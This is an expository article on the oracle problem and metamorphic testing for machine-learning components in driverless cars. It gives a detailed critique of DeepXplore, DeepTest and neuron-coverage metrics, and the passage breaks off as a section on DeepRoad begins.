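# Testing machine-learning components in driverless cars: the test oracle problem and metamorphic testing

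## What a test oracle is, and why learned driving software often lacks one

The software in a driverless car reads the sensors, works out what is around the car, chooses a path and a speed, and operates the steering, accelerator and brakes. Engineers test it on recorded drives, in a simulator or on a track, and compare its output with the correct output. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether the output of a test is correct. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or using one is too expensive. Much of a driverless car's software consists of machine-learning components, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The oracle problem is very common when testing these components.

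### From sensors to steering

In the traditional design, the driving software is a chain of components. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) deliver raw data many times a second, and a single LiDAR unit can produce more than a million points per second. The perception component turns the data into a list of objects, each with a position, a size and a type such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. The decision component uses this list and a map to predict how other road users will move and choose the car's path and speed. A controller then converts these into steering angles, throttle and brake pressure.

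Machine learning is most firmly established in perception. Nobody knows how to write rules that pick a pedestrian out of a grid of pixel values, so engineers collect images, pay people to mark the pedestrians in them, and adjust the weights of a neural network until its outputs match the marks. Engineers also commonly use learned models to predict how other road users will move. The software that chooses the car's path may use a learned model, hand-written rules and optimisation, or a mixture. The controller is usually conventionally engineered, for instance as a formula that steers harder the further the car has strayed from its path.

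An end-to-end model replaces most of this chain with one learned network that maps sensor data directly to steering, speed or a path. In the chain, perception passes a list of objects to the decision stage, and a tester can check whether the cyclist is on it. An end-to-end model need not contain such a list. Without one, if the model steers three degrees to the left, the tester can judge only that steering angle. Checking the list can also mislead, however, because some perception errors do not affect the drive. Overlooking a parked car behind a wall has no consequence, and reporting a motorcyclist as a cyclist may still lead to exactly the right braking.

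### What the usual oracles can decide

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978 and defines an oracle D as a partial function. D takes a record of what the tester did to a system and how the system responded, and returns true if the behaviour was acceptable or false if it was not. The function is partial because it may return nothing for some records. The paper compares D with an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable (D(a) implies G(a) for any test record a), and complete if it accepts everything acceptable (G(a) implies D(a)). An unsound oracle misses faults because it accepts some unacceptable behaviour. An incomplete one can raise false alarms, reporting a failure where the system behaved acceptably. In general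 no oracle is both sound and complete, so what matters in practice is which errors an oracle makes and how often.

Some driving behaviour has a written specification. If the speed limit is 50 km/h, a simulator can log the car's speed at every step, and a one-line check shows whether the car obeyed the limit. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes oracles of this sort, which express each safety property or traffic rule as a condition on the states of a scenario and return pass or fail for each one. The paper also shows that either result can mislead. If another vehicle cuts in so late that no braking within the car's physical limits could prevent a collision, the car fails the "no collision" rule despite doing nothing wrong. If the car meets a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive through without changing anything, it passes, but the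 result does not distinguish careful driving from reckless driving.

Choosing scenarios carefully can resolve both of those cases. Perception is harder, because a specification would have to state which arrangements of pixels or laser points count as a pedestrian. Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, observe that people have no agreed definition of a pedestrian. Someone pushing a scooter might count, as might a worker standing waist-deep in a manhole, and the specification would have to settle every such case before a program could apply it.

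Where no specification exists, a tester can use a second program as the reference. Another team writes its own version, perhaps in another programming language, and the tester compares the two programs' outputs for the same input. Barr and colleagues credit this idea to Davis and Weyuker, who called the second program a pseudo-oracle. It works well for a car's route planner. If one program returns a shortest route of 15.0 km and the other finds a drivable route of 14.2 km, the first is wrong. Comparing two learned detectors is less informative. If they disagree about whether a shape 80 metres ahead is a cyclist, the tester knows that one is wrong but not which. They may also agree only because both were trained on similar images with the same gaps. Testers also routinely compare software with its earlier release to check that a change has broken nothing. However, retraining a network shifts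 many outputs at once, some of them for the better, and a difference from the old release does not show whether the new output is better or worse.

Machine-learning engineers rely mostly on labels, which are answers that a person or a trusted instrument has attached to recorded inputs. For example, an annotator draws a box around a cyclist in a camera frame, and the network passes if it reports a cyclist in a box that overlaps the annotator's by enough. Apart from the annotators' mistakes, this is a good oracle for the labelled recordings, but it can't judge new frames until someone labels them. Labels are weaker oracles for driving decisions. The obvious label for a decision is whatever the human driver did at the time, but if the driver waited behind a stopped delivery van, that doesn't mean overtaking would have been wrong. In a simulation, there is also the problem that once the software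 drives differently from the recorded driver, the rest of the recording describes a situation that no longer exists. A label is an estimate of the ground truth, although engineers often call the label itself "ground truth". Barr and colleagues use the term for something nobody can know outside trivial cases.

That leaves people to judge the output directly. A reviewer who watches a clip of a lane change can say that it was too abrupt for a wet road, and can consider things that no rule lists. Barr and colleagues divide the work this takes into two parts: the number of cases a person has to check, and the effort of understanding each one. Automatically generated tests increase both, because there are many of them and they often show unfamiliar situations, which people take longer to judge. People cannot inspect some outputs at all. For example, no reviewer can go through a LiDAR frame point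 by point to confirm that the software grouped the points correctly. Reviewers may also disagree about an output, as two competent drivers might about the delivery van.

The simplest oracle reports a fault whenever the program crashes, meaning that it aborts or hangs, whatever the input was. This requires no knowledge of driving. It would catch a malformed LiDAR frame that stops the perception component, but not a frame that the component processes normally while leaving a cyclist off its list of detected objects. Testers rely heavily on this oracle even for ordinary software. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) inspected 1,068 fuzz drivers, small programs that feed masses of automatically generated inputs to open-source libraries. They found that 63.9% could detect a fault only through a crash, and that only 18.9%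 checked whether the library did its job correctly. One of their examples is a data-compression library, for which a correct result is far easier to define than it is for driving.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

Both engineers and critics call learned driving software unpredictable. The word refers to three different conditions, and a test that detects one may miss the others.

Sometimes nobody can state the right answer beforehand. In the delivery van example, the van is stopped in the car's lane and traffic is coming the other way. The car may wait, or it may overtake through a large enough gap, at a range of speeds and along countless slightly different paths. If a tester writes down one path as the expected output, the test will reject other good driving. Writing down every acceptable path would involve most of the work of designing the decision component. The problem is a gap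 in the tester's knowledge, so it would remain even if the software behaved flawlessly.

"Unpredictable" can also mean that an irrelevant change in the input changes the answer. Hu and colleagues give an example in which they ran YOLO v4, a widely used object detector, on a street photograph and on a copy with random noise added to its pixel values. The noise was normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.001, and the two pictures looked the same to a person. In the noisy copy, the detector labelled a street sign as a traffic light, but it also found a car that it had missed in the original. Comparing the outputs shows that the detector is inconsistent, but not which image it handled better overall.

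The demonstration uses only one photograph, and its limit for "invisible" noise may be too high. Hu and colleagues used a mathematical model of human vision instead of human observers, and under that model noise is invisible up to a variance of 0.067. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common in image software, that variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about a quarter of the whole range, which most people would surely notice. The noise in their test was far weaker, with a standard deviation of about 3% of the range, so the example still holds even if the limit is wrong.

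In its third sense, the word means that the same scenario gives different results when repeated. This may happen because a path planner draws random candidate paths, because messages from different sensors arrive in a different order, or because parallel processors add the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently. The simulator can also add variation, which makes it hard to know what a single failed run means.

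Only this last condition involves randomness, and a fully deterministic network can have both of the others. For example, a detector with fixed weights and deterministic arithmetic might compute a score between 0 and 1 and report a pedestrian whenever the score is at least 0.5. If an image scores 0.502, the detector reports a pedestrian on every run. If a copy with a little added noise scores 0.499, it reports none on every run. The detector is perfectly repeatable but unstable, because a small change in the image changes its output. The tester also can't infer from repeatability whether a pedestrian was there, since a network can give the same wrong answer on every run.

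Li and colleagues use the similar-sounding word "determinacy" for a different property. An autopilot has it if, whenever it completes a manoeuvre from some starting state, it also completes the manoeuvre when the test begins at any state it passed through on the way. They pair this with "rationality", which means that passing a hard test implies passing the easier ones. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested failed to satisfy these properties, which makes it harder to cover a large space of situations with a modest number of tests. For most of these systems, if the autopilot gets safely across a junction with an oncoming car 40 metres away, testers can't safely conclude that it also manages with the car at 60 metres.

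### From non-testable programs to metamorphic testing

Programmers knew about the oracle problem long before they worked on driverless cars. *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), by the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, describes programs for which no oracle exists or for which applying one is impractically hard. People write many of these programs because they don't already know the answer. Weyuker's examples came from conventional computing, but the description fits a perception component well.

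Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) took up Weyuker's point in *Metamorphic Testing*, although they open their report by complaining that testers valued the tests that revealed errors and made no further use of the "successful" ones that revealed none. They proposed building new tests from the successful ones, on the assumption that the program still contained errors that the first test had missed. One of their examples is a program that finds a number's position in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving the list. Their version contains an error that makes it skip one entry whenever it moves to the upper half. Given 25, it correctly returns position 6. The new tests search for 25's neighbours in the list, 18 and 40, and the program wrongly reports both as absent.

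In that case the tester can see the right answer in the list. Their example of a shortest-path program shows what to do when the tester can't see the right answer. Given a large network of two-way roads, the program returns the shortest route from x to y. Confirming that no shorter route exists would mean searching an enormous number of alternatives. But the tester can also ask for the route from y to x, and the two lengths must be equal. If they differ, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without knowing the true length. Another check takes a point v on the returned route and asks for the shortest routes from x to v and from v to y, whose lengths must add up to the original length.

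Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review that shares its main title with the 1998 report, supply the formal version. Let f be the function that a program should compute, with inputs from a set X and outputs from a set Y. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of f that connects two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ with their outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). Formally it is a relation

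R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2.

The tester picks some of the inputs freely (the source tests) and uses them, and sometimes their outputs, to construct the rest according to R (the follow-up tests). The check with the intermediate point v uses outputs in this way. The tester then runs the actual program P on all the inputs and checks whether R still holds with P's outputs in place of f's. If it doesn't, this is called a violation, and it proves that P does not compute f, because R follows logically from f. Metamorphic testing is the practice of running a program on related inputs and checking such relations between the outputs.

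A metamorphic relation must involve at least two inputs, which rules out some checks. For example, it is useful to check that the sine of any number lies between −1 and 1, but that property concerns one input at a time, so it is not a metamorphic relation. Running two separately written programs on one input does not qualify either.

For many purposes a simpler form is enough. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, which presents a tool for testing learned decision-making programs, write it as

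rᵢ(x, y) ⟹ rₒ(P(x), P(y)).

If the inputs x and y stand in the relation rᵢ, then the outputs must stand in the relation rₒ. For a pedestrian detector, rᵢ might be that image y is image x shifted 20 pixels to the right. Then rₒ would be that every box has moved 20 pixels to the right and every object has kept its type, except for objects at the edge of the picture. Hu and colleagues call the box position equivariant because it must change with the input, and the type invariant because it must stay the same. The outputs need not be equal. In one *Gimitest* example, a simulated spacecraft must land under increased gravity, and the tester expects more thrust.

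The sine function shows the method at its cleanest. For every x, in radians,

sin(x) = sin(π − x).

Take x = 1 as the source test. The follow-up test is π − 1 ≈ 2.141593. Now suppose a programmer has approximated the sine by the first two terms of its series, P(x) = x − x³/6. The program returns P(1) ≈ 0.8333, which looks plausible. For the follow-up test it returns P(2.141593) ≈ 0.5046. The relation demands equal values, so the program is wrong, and the tester has found this out without looking up a single sine. (The true value of both is about 0.8415.)

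Another programmer uses a parabola with roughly the right shape, Q(x) = 4x(π − x)/π². Here Q(1) ≈ 0.8680 and Q(2.141593) ≈ 0.8680, so the relation holds. It holds for every other input too, because replacing x by π − x only swaps the two factors x and π − x. But Q is not the sine, and it fails a second relation, sin(−x) = −sin(x), since Q(−1) ≈ −1.6785 and −Q(1) ≈ −0.8680. Even so, a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies both relations, and so does one that returns twice the sine. Satisfying a metamorphic relation is therefore necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Similarly, a steering network that holds the wheel straight whatever the camera shows will satisfy any relation that requires steering to stay the same when the weather changes.

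Using several metamorphic relations can catch faults that a single relation misses. Chen and colleagues' 2018 review cites an experiment on six programs in which an average of three to six sufficiently different relations per program exposed at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect. The review also describes how one simple relation uncovered more than 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used C compilers. Under that relation, deleting statements that a program never reaches for a given input should not change how the compiled program behaves on that input.

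Those successes rest on relations that follow from a definition of correct output, and no comparable definition of good driving exists. The review defines a necessary property as one that a person can deduce from the algorithm, as sin(x) = sin(π − x) can be deduced from the definition of the sine. "Fog should not change the steering angle" is a judgement about driving, and a reasonable person could object that fog calls for lower speed and perhaps a different line through a bend. A violation of such a relation is therefore evidence of a fault but not proof, and some violations may be false alarms. Tolerances are also harder to set. Even a correct sine program may return values that differ in the last decimal place, so the tester allows a tiny difference, but a steering network needs a tolerance in degrees, which no theorem determines. Gross and colleagues warn that many relations reveal little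 because they concern trivial properties or tolerate too large a deviation.

Outputs that vary between runs are another complication, because a test that requires equal outputs would fail a program that is working as intended. Barr and colleagues describe two responses from earlier research. One replaces equality with a looser requirement, such as overlap between two sets of results. The other repeats each test and compares the results statistically.

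### What the safety standards ask for

Car makers already have a standard for checking safety-related software, ISO 26262. Its software part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), starts from written safety requirements and proceeds through design and coding to verification and testing. That sequence suits a program that decides when to release an airbag, but not a learned detector, because nobody can write the requirement "recognise pedestrians" in a form that a test can check line by line. The standard also covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and expressly excludes nominal performance, yet a network that overlooks a pedestrian may be running exactly as its engineers built it. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), fills part of the gap by addressing hazards that arise when a system's specification or performance is insufficient,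 even though nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies this to AI components. It deals with their "output insufficiencies" and describes properties from which a manufacturer can build an argument that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO 26262 is in its second edition and the other two are in their first, and ISO has scheduled all three for revision. The next edition of ISO 26262 was still a working draft in March 2026, when the comment period on *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* closed, and the certification company UL did not expect publication before 2027 (*What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, 2024).

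## DeepTest: checking steering angles on altered camera images

In 2016 the online school Udacity held a public contest to build networks that predict a human driver's steering angle from camera images. Contestants received video filmed from behind a car's windscreen, with the driver's steering angle for each frame. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested three of the best entries with DeepTest, a tool they wrote that alters the images and checks whether a network's steering stays acceptable. DeepTest is an early application of metamorphic testing to driving, and the networks it tested are small by current standards, with roughly 1,900 to 19,000 neurons each.

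All three are end-to-end models that output only a steering angle. Epoch, which came sixth in the contest, looks at one image at a time. Chauffeur, which came third, condenses each image into a set of features and passes the features of the last 100 images to a second network with memory. Rambo, the runner-up, merges the outputs of three networks and works on the differences between three consecutive images. Epoch's makers had not released a trained version, so Tian and colleagues trained it from the published instructions.

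### Using other networks as the oracle

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which shares two authors with DeepTest, had just tried a different oracle. It gave the same image to several neural networks built for the same task and treated any disagreement as an error by at least one of them. The networks serve as a pseudo-oracle, which needs no labels.

DeepXplore constructs disagreements instead of waiting for them. It starts from an unlabelled image x to which all the networks give the same answer c, picks one network j at random, and changes the pixels so as to increase

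Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − a · F_j(x)[c] + b · f_n(x).

Here F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence in the answer c, f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no earlier test has activated, and a and b are weights that the tester sets. Increasing the sum keeps the other networks confident in c, lowers network j's confidence in c, and raises neuron n's output. Neural networks are differentiable, so the program can calculate how changing each pixel affects the sum, change the image slightly to increase it, and repeat until the networks' answers differ. Constraints on these changes keep the images plausible. In the main steering experiment, the program could only make the whole image lighter or darker.

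Pei and colleagues tested three steering networks this way. Starting each run with 2,000 images, they found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 images on which the networks disagreed. In one example, a network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

If every network makes the same mistake, the networks don't disagree and DeepXplore finds nothing. Pei and colleagues acknowledged this but thought it unlikely to matter, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But their own three steering networks are all variants of one Nvidia design, DAVE-2, and learned from the same Udacity recordings, so they share any gaps in those recordings. Retraining can also spread a shared mistake, because Pei and colleagues suggested labelling the new images by majority vote. If two of the three networks made the same error,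 the third would be trained to treat it as correct.

DeepTest needs only one network. It compares the network's steering angle for an altered image with the human driver's angle for the original, relying on an assumption about which alterations should leave the driver's angle valid.

### Altering the images

DeepTest alters camera images in nine ways. It changes brightness by adding a constant to every pixel value and contrast by multiplying every pixel value by a constant. It can shift, enlarge, shear or rotate the image to imitate a different camera position or the movement of objects, and it can blur the image. It adds fog and rain using combinations of Adobe Photoshop filters. Later tools took up the problem of making such weather look realistic.

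Some of the settings are extreme. Rotations range from 3 to 30 degrees, shifts from 10 to 100 pixels in each direction, and enlargements from 1.5 to 6 times. It isn't obvious that the steering angle should stay the same after all of these changes. If the picture shifts sideways, the road appears where it would to a car further to one side of its lane, and a good driver in that position would steer back towards the middle.

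Single alterations are easy to apply exhaustively, but combinations are far too numerous. DeepTest chooses among them by neuron coverage, a measure that Pei and colleagues introduced in *DeepXplore*. For a set of tests T and a network with the set of neurons N, it is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|.

DeepTest rescales the outputs within each layer and counts a neuron as active if its output exceeds a threshold t of 0.2. This measure is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes, which programmers use to find code that no test has reached. Code coverage is useless for a neural network because the program performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the image shows. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, ten random images executed every line of code but activated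 fewer than 4% of the neurons in each steering network at a threshold of 0.75.

DeepTest uses a greedy search, which keeps whatever helps immediately and never revisits those choices. It takes an image, applies two alterations with random settings, and runs the result through the network. If the new image activates a neuron that no earlier image has activated, DeepTest keeps the image as a starting point for later changes and saves the two alterations to try again soon. If not, it records a failed attempt, and after a set number of failures it moves on to another image.

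The search succeeds in raising neuron coverage. For the image-reading part of Chauffeur, 100 original images activated 46% of the neurons. Seven kinds of alteration, each applied at ten settings, produced 7,000 images that together activated 75%. The search reached 88% with 254 images. For Epoch, the corresponding figures were 25%, 41% and 51%. In one of Rambo's three networks, however, the 100 unaltered images already activated 97% of the neurons, so coverage had little room to increase.

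### From equal angles to a permitted error

Suppose the network predicts a steering angle of θₒ for the original image and θₜ for the altered one. If the alteration is irrelevant to steering, the simplest metamorphic relation is θₜ = θₒ. Tian and colleagues rejected exact equality because a road scene usually has no single correct steering angle. Requiring it would produce many false alarms, but allowing a very large difference between the two angles would miss real faults.

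To set the margin, they used the errors that the network makes anyway. Let θ̂ᵢ be the human driver's angle for image i, and θₒᵢ the network's angle for the same unaltered image. The mean squared error over n original images is

MSE_orig = (1/n) Σᵢ (θ̂ᵢ − θₒᵢ)².

DeepTest then requires that, for each altered image with output θₜᵢ,

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig.

The tester chooses λ. A larger value loosens the relation, so the test raises fewer false alarms but misses more faults.

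The network's original angle θₒᵢ no longer appears on the left-hand side. DeepTest compares the new angle with the human label, which the altered image inherits from the original, and uses the network's earlier outputs only to calculate their average error. So the method still needs labels. Steering labels are easy to collect because the car logs the driver's angle automatically, but relying on them limits the tests to scenes that somebody has driven through and recorded. The method also centres the range of acceptable angles on the driver's angle.

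Chauffeur's mean squared error on the original images was 0.06, so with λ = 5 the largest permitted error is √(5 × 0.06) = √0.30 ≈ 0.55. The paper does not give the unit of the mean squared error, but it says that the networks' outputs are steering angles divided by 25 degrees, the maximum in the dataset, so that they lie between −1 and 1. If the errors use the same scale, 0.55 corresponds to about 14 degrees, which is a wide margin. If the errors were in degrees, the permitted error would be only about half a degree, and many of the "potentially fatal" errors that Tian and colleagues describe would be too small to notice. The scaled reading therefore seems more likely, and the angles below rely on it.

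Fourteen degrees is more than half of the full steering range to one side. Suppose the human driver went straight on, and the network steered 12.5 degrees to the right on the original image and 12.5 degrees to the left on a slightly darker copy. Both outputs are within the margin, so DeepTest reports nothing, although the steering angle has moved by 25 degrees. A direct comparison of the two outputs would have caught this. DeepTest can also report a violation when the alteration has no effect. If a network is 15 degrees off on the original image and gives the same angle on the altered one, DeepTest reports a genuine error, but one that the change in weather or lighting didn't cause.

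The margin is also wider for less accurate networks. Rambo had a mean squared error of 0.05 and Epoch 0.10, so with λ = 5 Rambo may be wrong by 12.5 degrees and Epoch by almost 18. Comparing violation counts across the three networks is therefore risky, because the least accurate one has the easiest test.

### How the counts depend on the margin

Tian and colleagues added a filter for the simple alterations, because nobody knows the correct steering angle for a picture rotated by 30 degrees. They discarded an alteration at a given setting if the network's mean squared error on the altered images differed from its error on the originals by more than a limit ε. This removes many false alarms, but it can also hide serious faults. If a network steered badly on every darkened image, its average error would rise by more than ε, and the filter would discard that darkening, so the test would not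 report the fault.

DeepTest did not apply the filter to rain and fog, because these should leave the angle unchanged, or to the guided search, which combines several alterations. In the retraining experiment, Epoch's error was 0.10 on unaltered images and 0.18 in fog, a difference of 0.08. With the limit of 0.03 used elsewhere in the paper, the filter would have excluded fog for Epoch.

The table gives the number of violations for all three networks together, with ε = 0.03 for the simple alterations.

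| λ | Permitted error for Chauffeur | Simple alterations | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 2 | 8.7° | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

At λ = 1, brightness changes, blur and small shifts appear to be the networks' greatest weakness, but at λ = 10 they hardly seem to matter and fog appears to be the problem. The method provides no way to decide which value is right. The fog result is more convincing because it depends least on the choice of λ. At the loosest setting, which allows errors of up to 19 degrees for Chauffeur, 2,801 foggy images still produced violations.

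At λ = 5, which Tian and colleagues used for their detailed results, there are 6,339 violations in total, including 4,448 in fog and 741 in rain. (Their running text swaps these two figures, but the counts for the individual networks confirm the order in their tables.) Rambo in fog accounts for 4,112 of the total, or 65%, while Chauffeur had 201 violations in fog and Epoch 135. Rambo's 4,112 violations are probably not all separate faults. Rambo works on the differences between consecutive images, and fog makes those differences fainter, so one weakness may have shown up thousands of times. This explanation is a guess, but Pei and colleagues had already warned that a tester can generate any number of failing images from one root cause by making tiny changes to an image that already fails.

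Tian and colleagues all looked through the reported errors and agreed that 130 were false alarms, in which the network's angle was in fact safe. That is 2% of the total, but the large number of fog errors lowers this share. False alarms made up 8% of the errors from the simple alterations (27 of 330), about 6% from the guided search, and less than 1% from fog. Tian and colleagues described the inspection as subjective and approximate. It covered only the images that DeepTest had reported, so it did not measure how many bad angles the 14-degree margin let through.

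Training on the kinds of images that had caused failures reduced Epoch's errors. Tian and colleagues made foggy and rainy versions of one recorded drive, added a random 66% of them to Epoch's training data, and tested the retrained network on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the unaltered images. This shows that the network can learn to handle these particular filters, but it is weaker evidence about weather in general. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a random split puts many near-copies of the test images into the training set. The retrained network had also been trained on more images of that road than the original had, which may account for part of the gain.

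### Does activating more neurons find more faults?

DeepTest's search assumes that activating new neurons leads to new behaviour, but the paper's evidence for this is mixed. Tian and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the neurons an image activates and the steering angle the network returns. The correlation was strong for Epoch, at 0.78, but weak for Chauffeur (−0.10) and Rambo (−0.11). All three were statistically significant, but with thousands of images even a very weak correlation is significant. A coefficient of −0.10 means that one ranking explains about 1% of the variation in the other.

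The violations from the guided search don't settle the question either. The search kept 1,339 images, so if the 820 violations at λ = 5 came from those, about three in five images failed. That rate is very high, but the search also combines alterations, and heavily altered images would probably cause more failures however the program chose them.

Pei and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *DeepXplore*, running their tool on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term. In three pairs of runs, the tool found 871, 789 and 734 disagreements without the term and 776, 680 and 658 with it. Coverage rose by little more than one percentage point with the term. Pei and colleagues still counted this as a success because the term produced more varied images, as measured by how much their pixels differed from those of the starting image.

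Other researchers soon questioned the measure. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier work had credited coverage with finding faults that were really found by an adversarial search, which deliberately looks for small changes that make a network fail. Yan and colleagues then compared the two approaches directly. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which replicated their study, they found that a coverage-driven method uncovered fewer defects than one that followed the network's gradients, and did less to make networks robust.

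Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the broadest test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard methods of generating adversarial images and added a term, with an adjustable weight, that rewards spreading activity evenly over the neurons. This produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, with differing amounts of coverage, for eight networks, including two DAVE-2 steering networks from the DeepXplore experiments. They then calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images on which the network failed, for each combination of network, attack method and activation threshold. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, as coverage-guided testing requires, and 33 were negative. For the steering networks, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. More coverage also tended to make the images look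 less natural.

Part of the negative result may come from the design of the experiment. The added term and the attack both change the same pixels, but for different goals. As the term's weight rose from zero to its maximum, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. A search with two goals will usually do worse at each. This makes it hard to conclude that coverage is harmful, but a tester who uses coverage to guide a search, as DeepTest does, faces the same conflict. Harel-Canada and colleagues warned against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, though they did not call it useless.

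Other researchers defended the use of coverage. In *DeepEvolution*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) used seven coverage-guided search algorithms to alter images for two small image classifiers. Starting from 50 handwritten digits, the algorithms raised coverage from 45% to between 87% and 95% and found hundreds or thousands of misclassified images. Most of them also beat TensorFuzz, a tool from Google, at finding images that a network and its compressed version classify differently. But TensorFuzz is guided by coverage too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of coverage. Higher coverage also did not always mean more errors found. The algorithm that reached the highest coverage on the 50 digits, 94.85%, found 488 errors, while another found 1,702 at 94.55%.

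Other researchers tried to improve the measure. Some divided each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counted the sections that the tests reached. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes another approach, which looks at pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), Yuan, Pang and Wang accepted that the existing measures were only weakly related to the quality of a test suite. They proposed a measure without thresholds, based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together.

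Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) responded with a paper whose title begins *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showing that adding tests can lower coverage under the new measure. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but then the score depends on the order in which the tests run. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

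Kim and colleagues also argued that coverage and fault-finding need not rise together, because a test suite made up entirely of rare, difficult cases may reveal many faults while exercising little of the network's ordinary behaviour. This counts against some of coverage's critics, since on this view a weak correlation between coverage and successful attacks doesn't prove that coverage fails to measure breadth. DeepTest, however, used coverage to look for errors, and the evidence for that use is mostly unfavourable. DeepTest's oracle doesn't depend on coverage, so a tester could pick the alterations at random and check the steering angles in the same way.

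### One wrong angle and a whole drive

DeepTest tested its networks on still images and recorded frames, and the networks never controlled a car during the tests. In a moving car, each steering angle changes where the car goes and therefore what the camera records next, which engineers call a closed loop. With recorded images the loop is open, because the next frame shows what the human driver saw regardless of the network's output.

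The difference can reverse a ranking of errors. For example, suppose a car with 2.8 metres between its axles is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and its network updates the steering 20 times a second. If the front wheels point δ away from straight ahead and the tyres don't slip, the car follows a circle of radius 2.8/tan δ metres. An error of 14 degrees therefore puts it on a tight circle with a radius of about 11 metres. If the error lasts for only one frame, the car covers half a metre, moves about 1 centimetre sideways, and ends up pointing about 2.6 degrees off course. The next few frames can correct that, and a real steering mechanism would hardly have begun to respond.

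An error of 1 degree gives a turning radius of 160 metres and would pass DeepTest's check at every setting in the table. If the error persists in the same direction and nothing corrects it, the car is 1.25 metres off its line after two seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it has crossed the edge of the lane. Mean squared error can't distinguish a small, persistent error from a large, brief one. A network that is wrong by 14 degrees in one frame out of 196 and perfect in the others has the same mean squared error as a network that is always wrong by 1 degree, because 14² = 196.

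Whether the persistent error is dangerous depends on how the network steers once the car has drifted to the left. It may steer back, and the car then settles slightly off-centre and continues safely. Or it may steer badly because its training data contained few off-centre views, since human drivers spend most of their time near the middle of the lane. A recording of a well-driven car also contains few such views, so a tester who uses only recordings can't find out which will happen. The sideways shifts in DeepTest approximate these views, but DeepTest expects the steering angle to stay the same when it should change to bring the car back.

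Single-image tests are still useful because they are easy to run and repeat, and they show exactly which image caused the error. They are also more informative when the cause of the error persists. Fog, for example, lasts for many frames, and if it pushes the steering the same way in frame after frame, there may be no correct steering in between to bring the car back. A tester could check for this by looking for long runs of violations with errors in the same direction, which a total such as 4,112 doesn't reveal. Even then, the result would cover only steering. A careful driver also slows down in fog, which these networks couldn't do.

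In *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shin (2026) makes a similar argument about cars whose software is a chain of components. Safety depends on how the components interact while the car is moving, so measures of a single component, such as neuron coverage, can miss the failures that cause accidents. Shin proposes inserting faults into the messages between components during a simulated drive, for instance by deleting an obstacle from the perception component's list for one second. The proposal distinguishes faults that only change the steering or throttle from faults that lead to a breach of a safety rule, such as a collision. The paper reports no experiments, but the distinction is useful for DeepTest. A DeepTest violation shows that the steering angle was far from the human driver's, but to learn whether the car would have left the road, a tester has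 to let the network keep driving, at least in a simulator.

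## DeepRoad and its successors: when the test image is itself generated

DeepTest imitated rain by drawing streaks over a sunny picture, and fog by dimming the picture and mixing in something like smoke. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that neither looks realistic. Real fog thickens with distance, and real rain wets the windscreen and blurs the view. If a steering network fails on an unrealistic image, the tester can't tell whether the fault lies in the network or in the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on video of snow and rain, and used it to add those conditions to sunny recordings.

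### Snow without paired photographs

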